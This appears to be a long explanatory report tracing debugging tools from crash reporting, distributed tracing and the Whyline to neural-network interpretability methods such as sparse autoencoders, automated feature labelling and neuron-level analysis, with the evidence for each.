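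The server then decides which function to treat as the cause of the crash. This is often not the function that was running when the program crashed. Suppose an invoicing program passes a bad address to `memcpy`, a standard function that copies memory, and the crash happens inside `memcpy`. The server gives each active function a priority from 0 to 5, with 0 for functions like `memcpy` that are never the root cause, 1 for the core of Windows and 4 for most other code. It picks the function with the highest priority, here the one in the invoicing program that called `memcpy`. The server uses about 500 rules of this kind to sort the reports. Microsoft keeps the debug information for every release of its own programs, so the server can find function names even though the copies on users' computers don't include them.

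Programmers start with the bucket that has the most reports. In trial versions of four Office programs, a quarter of all reports fell into fewer than 0.3% of the buckets, so fixing a few bugs could help a lot of people. Glerum and colleagues admit that before this, the bugs that got attention tended to be the ones the loudest customers complained about.

Users only had to click to send a report, and their computers had an enormous variety of hardware and software. In one case, reports pointed to a part of Windows that seemed sound, but 96% of the affected computers had the same driver (a program that controls a device) from another company, far more than its share of the market. That company then found the bug in its code. Neither a single user nor a programmer with a single dump could have discovered this. Users also benefited directly, because the server directed them to a software update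 for 47% of crashes in the Windows kernel.

Glerum and colleagues report that programmers fixed 5,000 bugs that the system found in trial versions of Windows Vista, after other tools had already helped them fix over 100,000. One driver maker dealt with its 20 most common problems within 30 days of joining, and its share of kernel crashes fell from 7.6% to 3.8% in five months. Bugs that the system reported were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to be fixed than bugs that people reported. Glerum and colleagues think this is because the automatic reports contain the program's internal state, while people describe symptoms. That is plausible, but the two sets of bugs may also have differed in how serious or common they were.

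The sorting is far from perfect. For PowerPoint, up to 37% of reports may have ended up outside the main bucket for their bug, which would make some bugs look rarer than they were. More basically, the computer can report only failures it detects, such as a crash, a program that stops responding or a failed installation. The invoicing program with the plus sign would run for years without sending a report unless its programmer had included a check on the total.

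### Following one request through many machines

At Google, a single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. An engineer might see that searches were slow without knowing which services took part in them that week, let alone how those services worked. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the tool Google built to address this problem.

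Dapper gives each request a trace identifier, a random number that travels with it from service to service. Each piece of work done for the request is a span. A span has a name, a number, start and end times, and the number of its parent, which is the span that called for the work. Every machine writes its spans to a local file. Dapper later collects the spans with the same trace identifier and uses the parent numbers to arrange them in a tree.

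Suppose a shop has split its invoicing program into three services. The web service receives a customer's request to see an invoice and passes it to the invoice service, which calls the price service once for each of two items. A customer complains that the page is slow, and the trace looks like this (the timings are invented):

```
span 1  web: show invoice               0–940 ms
  span 2  invoice: build invoice       20–920 ms
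    span 3  price: look up item 1      40–70 ms
    span 4  price: look up item 2      80–880 ms
```

The web service took 940 milliseconds and the invoice service 900. Both look slow from outside because they spent most of that time waiting for other services. Subtracting the time of the spans directly below each one leaves the web service 40 milliseconds of its own and the invoice service 70. The first price lookup took 30 milliseconds and the second 800. The engineer now knows to talk to the team that runs the price service, and can show them which lookup to examine. If that team has added notes to its spans, as Dapper allows, the engineer might also see that the price service had a stored copy of the first price but had to fetch the second from a database.

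Clocks on different machines never agree exactly, which could make a service appear to answer a request before receiving it. Dapper's analysis tools limit this error by using the fact that a request always leaves one machine before it reaches the other.

Most programmers at Google didn't have to do anything for Dapper to trace their services. Nearly all the company's services communicated through the same few libraries, so the Dapper team only had to add tracing code there, fewer than 1,000 lines in C++. This would be harder at a company whose services communicate in many different ways.

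Recording every request would have slowed services too much. In a test on web search, it raised the average response time by 16.3%. Recording one request in 16 raised it by about 2%, which was within the margin of error, and Dapper's first production version recorded one in 1,024. That is enough for a busy service because any pattern that matters will occur thousands of times. It is less useful to the customer with the slow invoice, whose request would probably not be in the sample. Services with little traffic can record every request, and Google was moving to a system that adjusted the rate automatically.

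Engineers could use Dapper's early prototype only with patient help from its developers. After Google added a web page where engineers could pick a service, see its typical patterns and open an example, about 200 people used it on a normal weekday and 750 to 1,000 in a week. They often sent each other links to particular traces. Sigelman and colleagues report that even their most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about why a complex request was slow. They also report that a team that checks advertisements used Dapper's data to make its service, by the team's estimate, about 100 times faster.

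These users were all software engineers, but they diagnosed services they hadn't written and in many cases had never heard of. Dapper mainly showed them where the time went. It couldn't always show why, since a request could be slow only because others were ahead of it in a queue. It also left out message contents to protect privacy, so an engineer could see that the price service had responded but not whether the price was right.

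### What observability means

People now usually describe tools like these with the word "observability", which Rudolf Kálmán introduced in 1960 in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. A system has a state, such as the position and speed of a car, and outputs, which are whatever the sensors measure. The system is observable if you can work out its full state from its outputs over time.

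If a car moves at a constant speed, an observer can work out that speed from a sensor that reports the car's position, but can't work out the position from a sensor that reports only the speed. There is a general test for linear systems, in which the state *x* is a list of *n* numbers, its rate of change is *Fx* and the output is *Hx*, where *F* and *H* are matrices. The system is observable exactly when the matrix made by stacking *H*, *HF*, *HF*² and so on up to *HF*<sup>*n*−1</sup> has rank *n*, meaning that *n* of its rows are independent. The car's state is its position and speed, so *n* is 2. The position sensor gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are independent. The speed sensor gives (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the rank is only 1.

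Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) showed that a linear system's inputs and outputs determine only the part of it that is both observable and controllable. An unobservable part could behave quite differently without changing the outputs.

Software engineers use "observability" more loosely. An early example is Cantrill's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2006), which calls for tools to shift from development to production and from single programs to whole systems. OpenTelemetry defines observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from the outside without knowing how it works inside. The O'Reilly chapter sets a stricter standard, requiring that engineers be able to understand any state the system gets into, however strange, without adding code to investigate it. These definitions all keep Kálmán's idea of inferring a system's internal state from its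 outputs. But software engineers can choose what a program outputs, so if a program is unobservable, it is usually because its programmers didn't make it output enough.

OpenTelemetry also gives programs a common way to emit logs, traces and metrics, which are numbers summarised over time, such as the share of requests that fail. Its traces consist of spans with parents, like Dapper's, and it gives standard names to common facts. For example, `http.response.status_code` is always the code that a web server returns to show whether a request worked. A tool can therefore read data from a running service that the tool's makers have never seen, roughly as DWARF allowed debuggers to do with programs. O'Reilly's *The State of Modern Observability* (2024) reported that the software industry was already adopting OpenTelemetry broadly.

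### Dashboards and understanding

A common objection is that these platforms produce charts and alerts faster than anyone's understanding grows. The O'Reilly chapter makes much the same argument against older monitoring tools and against sellers who relabel them as observability. With those tools, a team guesses how its system might fail, sets a threshold for each guess and gets an alert when a number crosses it. After a while the team spends its time adjusting thresholds, and when something new goes wrong, none of the charts covers it. Sites, in *Benchmarking "Hello, World!"*, adds that tools for observing large distributed systems aren't keeping up with the systems' complexity.

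The chapter's reply is that engineers should keep a detailed record of each request instead of a few averages. The record might have hundreds of fields, including the user, the machine and the version of the software. If the 142nd slowest user complains, an engineer can pull up that person's requests, see what they have in common and check whether anyone else has the same problem. Averages don't allow this because nobody can separate them into individual requests again. (The same is true of DTrace's summaries, which answer the question someone asked at the time but not a different one the next morning.)

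The authors acknowledge that they sell observability tools, and their claim that nobody needs to predict the questions is too strong. Somebody still has to choose the fields, and a fact that no field contains can't be recovered, just as the car's position can't be recovered from a speed sensor alone. But recording many facts about each request lets people answer many more questions than a fixed set of charts does. Alerts remain useful for faults that have happened before, and responding to them may take little skill. Diagnosing a new fault still takes someone who can use one answer to think of the next question, as the engineers did with the stock ticker.

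## Did better debugging tools let more people find faults?

Each new kind of debugging tool seems to have let people diagnose faults with less knowledge of the machine or the program. But most of the evidence comes from the tools' makers and seldom includes a comparison. Tuthill and Dunlap praised dbx without measuring anything. Microsoft counted the bugs its programmers fixed, but nobody knows how many they would have found anyway. Controlled experiments are rare. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) found only a handful of studies with programmers in 30 years of research on automated debugging. These studies had fewer than 100 participants in total, and most of the programs they debugged were trivial.

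### Asking why something happened

The best results come from the Whyline, a tool that lets people ask questions about what they see on the screen. Its designers, Ko and Myers, had noticed that a programmer who sees something wrong first guesses which code is responsible, then checks the guess with a debugger. In their studies, the first guess was wrong almost 90% of the time, and a breakpoint in the wrong place doesn't help much.

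*Designing the Whyline* reports Ko and Myers's 2004 test of the first version in Alice, a simple programming environment for making 3D worlds. Master's students had 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game. One student, working without the Whyline, forgot to add the event that makes the ghost move, and stared at the screen for 75 seconds before realising it. Another student made the same mistake with the Whyline. When she opened its menu of "why didn't" questions about the ghost, the tool highlighted the movement code, and within 8 seconds she saw that nothing called it. In six such matched cases, students with the Whyline found the error 7.8 times faster on average. They also completed an average of 3.2 of the game's six parts, compared with 2.25 for students without it.

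That is a big difference, but it compares only five students who had the tool with four from an earlier study who didn't. Ko and Myers also improved the Whyline between sessions. The first student wanted to ask why something had not happened, couldn't, and called the tool useless, while it helped the fifth student with every question.

A later version of the Whyline works with Java, a language that professionals use. It records a run of the program, and afterwards the user goes to the moment when something looked wrong and clicks on it. The Whyline then offers questions generated from the program's code, and answers them by following the recording backwards through the steps that produced the output. In *Debugging Reinvented*, Ko and Myers tried it in 2008 on a painting program whose blue slider didn't work. A user could click on a line of the wrong colour, ask why it had that colour, and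 follow the answer to the code that created the colour, which used the green slider's value for blue.

Nine people used the Whyline to look for this bug. Most described themselves as novices, and one had never seen a line of code. They took a median of 4 minutes, compared with 10 for 18 expert Java programmers without the Whyline in an earlier study. The novices also tended to be faster than experienced programmers who had the tool, because the novices just asked why the line was that colour, while the experienced programmers looked for questions that would test their own theories.

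This is the most direct evidence that a debugging tool can let someone find a fault in code they could not have written, but it covers only one bug in a 500-line program. An experimenter was there to explain the interface, and the participants had to find the cause of the bug but not fix it. The experts had also been interrupted about every three minutes. Ko and Myers excluded the interruptions from the experts' times but could not remove the effect on the experts' concentration.

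The strictest test came a year later, when Ko and Myers, in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, gave 20 master's students in software engineering two real bugs from ArgoUML, a program of 150,000 lines. Half of them used the Whyline. The others used a breakpoint debugger with the same windows and menus, so only the method of debugging differed. The first task was to remove a useless checkbox, and all ten Whyline users and three of the others succeeded. The second bug made a class disappear from a list if another class had the same name. Four Whyline users solved it, and none of the others did.

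These students were trained programmers, so the experiment doesn't show that novices could have done the same. For the second bug, Whyline users often found the faulty part of the program but then took a long time to understand what was wrong with it. The Whyline can trace what caused an output, but it has no information about what the program was supposed to do.

It also needs a complete recording. Recording made five test programs between 1.7 and 15 times slower, and Ko and Myers considered the method impractical for runs of more than a few minutes. The questions take their wording from the names in the code, so they are hard to understand when those names are cryptic.

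### A list of suspicious lines

Other researchers tried to have software do the searching. Tarantula, a well-known example, runs a program's tests and gives each line of code a score:

score = *F* / (*F* + *P*)

A line's score is *F* / (*F* + *P*), where *F* is the share of failing tests that execute the line and *P* is the share of passing tests that do. If both failing tests and two of eight passing tests execute a line, its score is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The programmer gets a list of lines, with the highest scores first. Researchers usually judged such tools by how high the faulty line ranked, assuming that a programmer would go down the list and recognise the fault on reaching it.

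Parnin and Orso tested whether programmers find faults faster with a list of program statements ranked by how likely each is to be faulty. They gave 24 graduate students 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One bug made square blocks in a version of Tetris rise when the player rotated them. Students with the list took 12 minutes 42 seconds on average to find the cause, and those without it took 14 minutes 14 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. For a harder bug, in a program that reads XML files, the list made no significant difference either.

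The ten students who solved both problems benefited from the list on the Tetris bug, taking 8 minutes 51 seconds with it and 14 minutes 28 seconds without it. Parnin and Orso picked out this group afterwards based on its results, which weakens the finding. If the finding is right, the tool mainly helped people who were already good at debugging.

The students' behaviour is more informative than their times. Ten students clicked on the faulty line, but only one of them then stopped using the list. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average, so seeing the line was not enough to recognise the fault. Most students jumped around the list looking for lines that fitted their own ideas, while the weakest mostly went through it in order. In a follow-up with ten more students, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty Tetris line from 7th place to 35th and the faulty XML line from 83rd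 to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, although with so few students only a large effect would have been detectable.

The Whyline and Tarantula both narrow down where to look, but only the Whyline shows how each piece of code is connected to the behavior that looked wrong. Many of the students said they wanted an explanation of why a line was on Tarantula's list. Designers of interpretability tools also have to choose between a ranked list of features, which is much easier to produce, and an account of how those features led to an answer.

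### Users who do not program

Anyone who writes a formula in a spreadsheet is programming, often without any training. Ko and Myers describe a system that Reichwein, Rothermel and Burnett designed for such people. Users mark values as right or wrong, and the system shows which formulas may be at fault. If the invoice from the first section were a spreadsheet, its owner could mark the price and quantity as right and the total as wrong, and the system would show that the formula for the total may be at fault. With Abraham and Erwig's tool, the user enters the correct value, and the tool suggests changes to the formula that would produce it. If the total should be 15 instead of 8, the tool could suggest replacing the plus sign with a multiplication sign. According to Ko and Myers, this is feasible because spreadsheets have a limited set of functions, and it may not work for more complex languages.

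Users of these tools need to know only what the answer should be, but they also have to keep using the tools. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work in which Burnett's group found that people are unlikely to keep using a debugging aid that doesn't seem useful after a few tries.

Kulesza and colleagues applied the idea to software that had learned from examples, which makes their study especially relevant to neural networks. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It multiplies the share of known messages in each folder by the probability of each word in the message for that folder's topic:

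Pr(topic | message) ∝ Pr(topic) × ∏ Pr(word | topic)

Suppose the hockey and baseball folders hold the same number of messages, and a message contains the words "goalie" and "team". If "goalie" is eight times as common in hockey messages as in baseball messages, and "team" is equally common in both, then hockey is eight times as likely as baseball, so its probability is 89%. The calculation uses only words and folder sizes, so EluciDebug can show all of it. Users can add or remove words and drag a bar up or down to change how much a word counts. Kulesza and colleagues call this explanatory debugging because the program shows its reasons and the user corrects them.

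They tested it on 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. The software began with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones, and everyone had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. Thirty-seven participants could only mark which folder a message belonged in, while the other 40 had the explanations and could also change the words. On a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, the software reached 0.85 for the group with explanations and 0.77 for the other group. The group with explanations also sorted far fewer messages by hand, an average of 47 compared with 182.

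But this advantage depended on EluciDebug starting with only ten words, a limit meant to avoid overwhelming people. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results using every word in the sorted messages, the group without explanations scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87, because it had sorted many more messages. Explanations helped people get more from each correction, but in this case sorting more messages and using a less readable model gave the most accurate result.

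People with explanations also scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the software worked, compared with 10.4 for the others. Part of the gap may come from a chart of important words, like the one in the program, that only they had during the test. Even with explanations, people mostly missed that the size of a folder affects the prediction, scoring 1.8 out of 8 on those questions, although the program had displayed this throughout.

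People without technical training can therefore correct a learned system, at least when its features are ordinary words and the whole calculation fits on a screen. Neither is true of a large neural network. Kulesza and colleagues note that someone could explain a network as if it were a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, but that this would explain a different model.

### What programmers use from day to day

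A tool that works in an experiment may still have little effect if people don't use it. Beller, Spruit and colleagues surveyed 176 developers for *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* (2018), and 81% said they used the debugger built into their programming software. They also recorded the activity of 458 developers over two months in 2016, and only 29% started the debugger. That figure is probably too low, because half of them took part for six days or less, and all of the most active tenth did use it. Those who used the debugger mostly used its basic features. About 93% of their breakpoints simply stopped the program at a line, and they hardly ever set conditions like the one in the dbx example.

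In the survey, 72% of developers said they used print statements. These work in any language, leave a record of earlier values, and don't stop the program. Even the experienced engineers Beller and colleagues interviewed found debuggers hard to use, and one called the debugger "a complicated beast". Most had taught themselves. After seeing the results, the developers of Eclipse, a popular programming environment, added a feature that someone had requested in 2004, a breakpoint that prints a message without stopping the program.

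People who maintain neural networks seem to be in a similar position. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* reports preliminary interviews with four academic researchers, some of whom relied on print statements. They often checked the dimensions of their data by hand at each stage, and one complained that every tutorial teaches how to build a model but none explains how to debug it. Another had trouble with the jargon in one tool's documentation. An interviewee from Iran could not use a popular tracking tool because of sanctions, a problem that a better interface would not have solved.

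### Needing less knowledge, or borrowing someone else's

Debugging tools have widened access in two ways. Some reduce what users must know. A dbx user doesn't need to understand machine code, and a novice with the Whyline could find a bug without knowing Java. Others let people reuse an expert's work. Windows users who clicked "send" on a crash report needed no debugging skill, because Microsoft's engineers had already written the rules for sorting crashes and, in many cases, the fix.

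Packaged expertise can reach far more people, but it works best for problems that an expert has already dealt with, and its users may never learn what went wrong. Someone with a new suspicion, such as the doctor who thinks a model is leaving out allergies, needs a tool they can investigate with. A regulator might be better served by a standard test that a specialist designed.

Some tools let programmers share debugging work. A Whyline recording contains everything needed to examine a failure, so one person can make the recording and send it to another. Beller and colleagues describe a system called Swarm Debug that collects programmers' debugging sessions to help others choose breakpoints, though its developers had tested it with only ten people. Programmers don't seem to share this kind of work routinely. One of the interviewees had never heard that Eclipse could export breakpoints, and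 another set new breakpoints each time.

### Six design moves

Six design choices account for most of the changes in who could use debugging tools. Each depends on conditions that often hold for ordinary programs but may not hold for neural networks.

| Design move | Examples | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attach names to internal state | Symbol tables, debug information | Someone chose meaningful names, and there is an accurate record of what each one refers to |
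| 2. Stop, inspect and change | Breakpoints in FLIT and dbx | Stopping does no harm, the user knows where to stop, and a change has no unintended effects |
| 3. Trace an outcome back to its causes | The Whyline, reverse debugging with rr, Dapper | The record includes every step that matters, and the chain of causes is short enough for a person to follow |
| 4. Let users ask in terms of visible behaviour | The Whyline, spreadsheet tools, EluciDebug | The fault shows in the output, the user can recognise it, and the tool can connect it to the right internal state |
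| 5. Collect safely and continuously, then group | DTrace, Windows Error Reporting | Recording costs little, software can detect the failure, and failures with the same cause look alike |
| 6. Share formats and access | DWARF, OpenTelemetry | Toolmakers agree on what to record, and the owner of a system lets others examine it |

The strongest experimental evidence is for letting users ask about visible behaviour and then tracing its causes. The Whyline does both, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Names and breakpoints alone were not enough in the ArgoUML experiment, where students who had them but not the Whyline mostly failed. Names are still essential, because the Whyline's questions would be unreadable without them.

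Microsoft and Google have reported large numbers for continuous collection, but there is no controlled comparison. Shared formats and access have the least evidence of this kind, although a lack of access can make every other improvement irrelevant.

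## Can the parts of a network be given names, as a symbol table names memory?

A debugger can show names because programmers chose them. In a neural network, researchers have to find units worth naming, then guess each unit's name from what it seems to do.

### Why single neurons are hard to name

The neuron is the obvious unit to name. Researchers from Anthropic and Harvard reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread (2022), an online journal, that some neurons match a recognisable feature of the input, but that this seems rare in large language models. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. The most famous example, according to Cammarata, is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

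Superposition would explain why one neuron can take part in many features. A space can hold only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, but a space with thousands of dimensions can hold vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles. A network could give each feature one of these directions, and many features would then share each neuron.

Features interfere with one another when their directions are not at right angles. Researchers measure how close two directions are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a strength of 2 in one looks like a strength of 0.2 in the other. This hardly matters when few features are active, and most passages of text are about only a few things. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that this sparsity makes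 it possible to work out which features produced a given activation. If hundreds were active at once, the small errors could add up and hide a real signal.

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, though, while superposition is only a theory about why they exist. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same. A neuron might also look polysemantic because it responds to a single thing that people have no word for.

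### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers have to recover the features' directions from the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on one layer of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. An activation there has 2,304 numbers, and the dictionary had 32 times as many entries, or 73,728 features. An SAE processes each activation in two steps:

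1. The encoder multiplies the activation, *x*, by a set of weights, adds a fixed number for each feature and replaces negative results with zero. This gives every feature a strength, *z*, which is zero for nearly all of them.
2. The decoder has a direction, *d*, for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get a rebuilt activation, *x̂* = *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>*d*<sub>m</sub>.

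Nobody supplies a list of features in advance. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over hundreds of millions of tokens:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>)

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers. The second is a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Instead of using this penalty, some newer SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

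Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary has three directions: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). A strength of 1.2 for A and 1.6 for B rebuilds the activation exactly, but so does a strength of 2 for C alone. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for A and B together and 0.2 for C, so training favours C. Reducing C's strength to 1.95 adds a squared error of 0.0025 but lowers the penalty to 0.195, so the total falls to 0.1975. The penalty therefore makes the SAE's reconstruction slightly wrong even when a perfect one is available.

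Suppose A stands for lists, B for medicines and C for drug allergies. This activation is then about a drug allergy according to the SAE, but about a list of medicines according to the other description, which is arithmetically just as good. The SAE uses C because that description is shorter, and shortness is only indirect evidence of what the network itself computes.

### From a direction to a label

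Training produces directions without names. A large SAE has far too many features for people to name each one by looking at what activates it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a language model do this instead.

In one study, researchers ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they then gave another model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and asked it to describe what the excerpts had in common. For example, one feature was active in "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Llama labelled it as words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

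The label depends on which excerpts the labelling model gets. If it gets only those where the feature is strongest, it tends to write a precise label that doesn't cover the weaker cases. If it gets excerpts from the whole range, the label may be too vague to mean anything.

Researchers judge a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. Another language model gets the label and some excerpts it has not seen. In a simulation test, it predicts how active the feature will be at every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values. In a detection test, it only decides whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In a fuzzing test, it decides whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones where the feature is active.

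Neuronpedia is a public website that catalogues such features and labels. Anyone can type in a sentence and see which features become active. It is the closest thing to a public symbol table for neural networks, though it can list several labels for one feature, while a symbol table has one name for each entry. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) used 49 features for which the site had 105 labels, at least two for each feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, remarked in 2025 that the features that become active on an arbitrary sentence don't seem to match their labels perfectly.

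The scores meant to help users decide which labels to trust are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) labelled and scored features many times while varying the text, the random choice of excerpts, the labelling model and the wording of the label. For simulation scores on a small model, the random choice of excerpts alone accounted for 59% of the variation, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. The average score changed little from one draw of excerpts to the next, but the ten best-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. Detection was the steadiest test, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. A user who sorts a catalogue by score may therefore see a nearly random selection of features at the top.

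Some features are also hard to understand from the text that activates them alone. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words connected with reputation. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, which can be in many kinds of text, so a label based only on the input doesn't explain it well.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Only features in the dictionary can have labels, and the dictionary is incomplete. Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average activation. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.85 for fully trained SAEs, so any information in the remaining 15% of the variance has no label.

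The part an SAE misses may include real features, not only noise. To test whether SAEs find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, some common and others very rare. Four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. The rare ones may be the most important to someone checking a hospital's model, for instance a feature for an allergy that few patients have.

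Real networks don't come with a list of true features, but researchers can train several SAEs on the same network and compare them. If there is one correct dictionary to find, the random values that training starts from should make no difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if both their encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and only 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

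Features that appeared in only one run could still be meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its counterpart in the other run was active on short groups of characters inside longer words. Compiling the invoicing program twice might put `total` at two different addresses, but both versions would have a `total`. By contrast, whether a user can find a feature for Supreme Court citations depends on which run the catalogue's owner published.

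Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found this less worrying. They trained 96 SAEs on the older model GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their figure is probably higher partly because they used a smaller dictionary, and larger dictionaries overlap less between runs. Most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions. The labels of unstable features were more often about spelling, with the word "substring" occurring in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Training several SAEs and keeping the features that recur could therefore make a catalogue more dependable, though it would take more computing. Recurrence would show that a feature isn't an accident of one run, but not that its label is right.

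A high-scoring label is weak evidence that a feature is real. Korznikov and colleagues trained some SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. Labels for these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares results like this to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had not corrected their statistics. According to the paper, SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

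### Google DeepMind's practical test

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful, so Smith and colleagues tried using SAEs to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, a task unrelated to interpretability. Some prompts included jailbreaks, passages meant to get around a model's refusals, and the final test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

Smith and colleagues compared SAE features with a linear probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one property from activations. They expected the probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples, and a few clean SAE features to work better on new jailbreaks. Instead, the probe scored 0.999 on the new jailbreaks, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse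 than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that SAEs lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. After this and similar results from other groups, the team paused its research on improving SAEs. Another possible reason is that the model has no single feature for harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no entry for it.

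The SAEs did help the team find a mistake in its data. One of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones was active on question marks. The harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have scored well without detecting harm. A linear probe would have used the same shortcut, but it has no label to reveal it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods, so SAEs may not be necessary even for this. Still, the label served the same purpose as a variable name in a debugger, because people who knew the task read it and realised that something was wrong.

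### Goodfire's case for naming neurons

All this work on dictionaries assumes that neurons are too tangled to name directly. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the evidence for this had been misread. He had helped produce some of that evidence, including a 2023 project at OpenAI that counted only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

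Cammarata's preliminary estimate, made with newer models and better tools, is that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related ones, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. He thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons gradually extending what they respond to. One neuron responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These uses look unrelated unless you know how one led to the next. The neuron for cats and cars simply responds to a V shape that both have, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

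More detailed evidence came in November from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, who are also at Goodfire. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. They tested three things:

- **Whether few neurons matter at a time.** They set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.
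- **Whether a neuron has few jobs.** They traced what drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output. Most neurons had one job, or one that mattered far more than the others.
- **Whether a short description predicts a neuron's behaviour.** AI agents wrote descriptions after running experiments. With a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text.

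A description that is only roughly right could pass a detection test, because telling passages from random text is fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test. They switched a neuron off and substituted the activations that a model predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This result is more convincing than a detection score because the rest of the network ran on the predicted values.

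The sparsity result is less impressive when other models are included. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Goodfire experiment had also left alone a group of neurons that processes every token. If those are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%.

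Preserving nearly everything the model does takes 286,000 labels for each token, which is too many for anyone to read, however good they are. But someone investigating a fault usually cares about only one behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. They also found that neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

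Other critics doubt that the results will hold where people most need them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the difficulty of interpreting a model depends on the text researchers examine, but much of the reason for looking inside models is that they may behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training. The news report also cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

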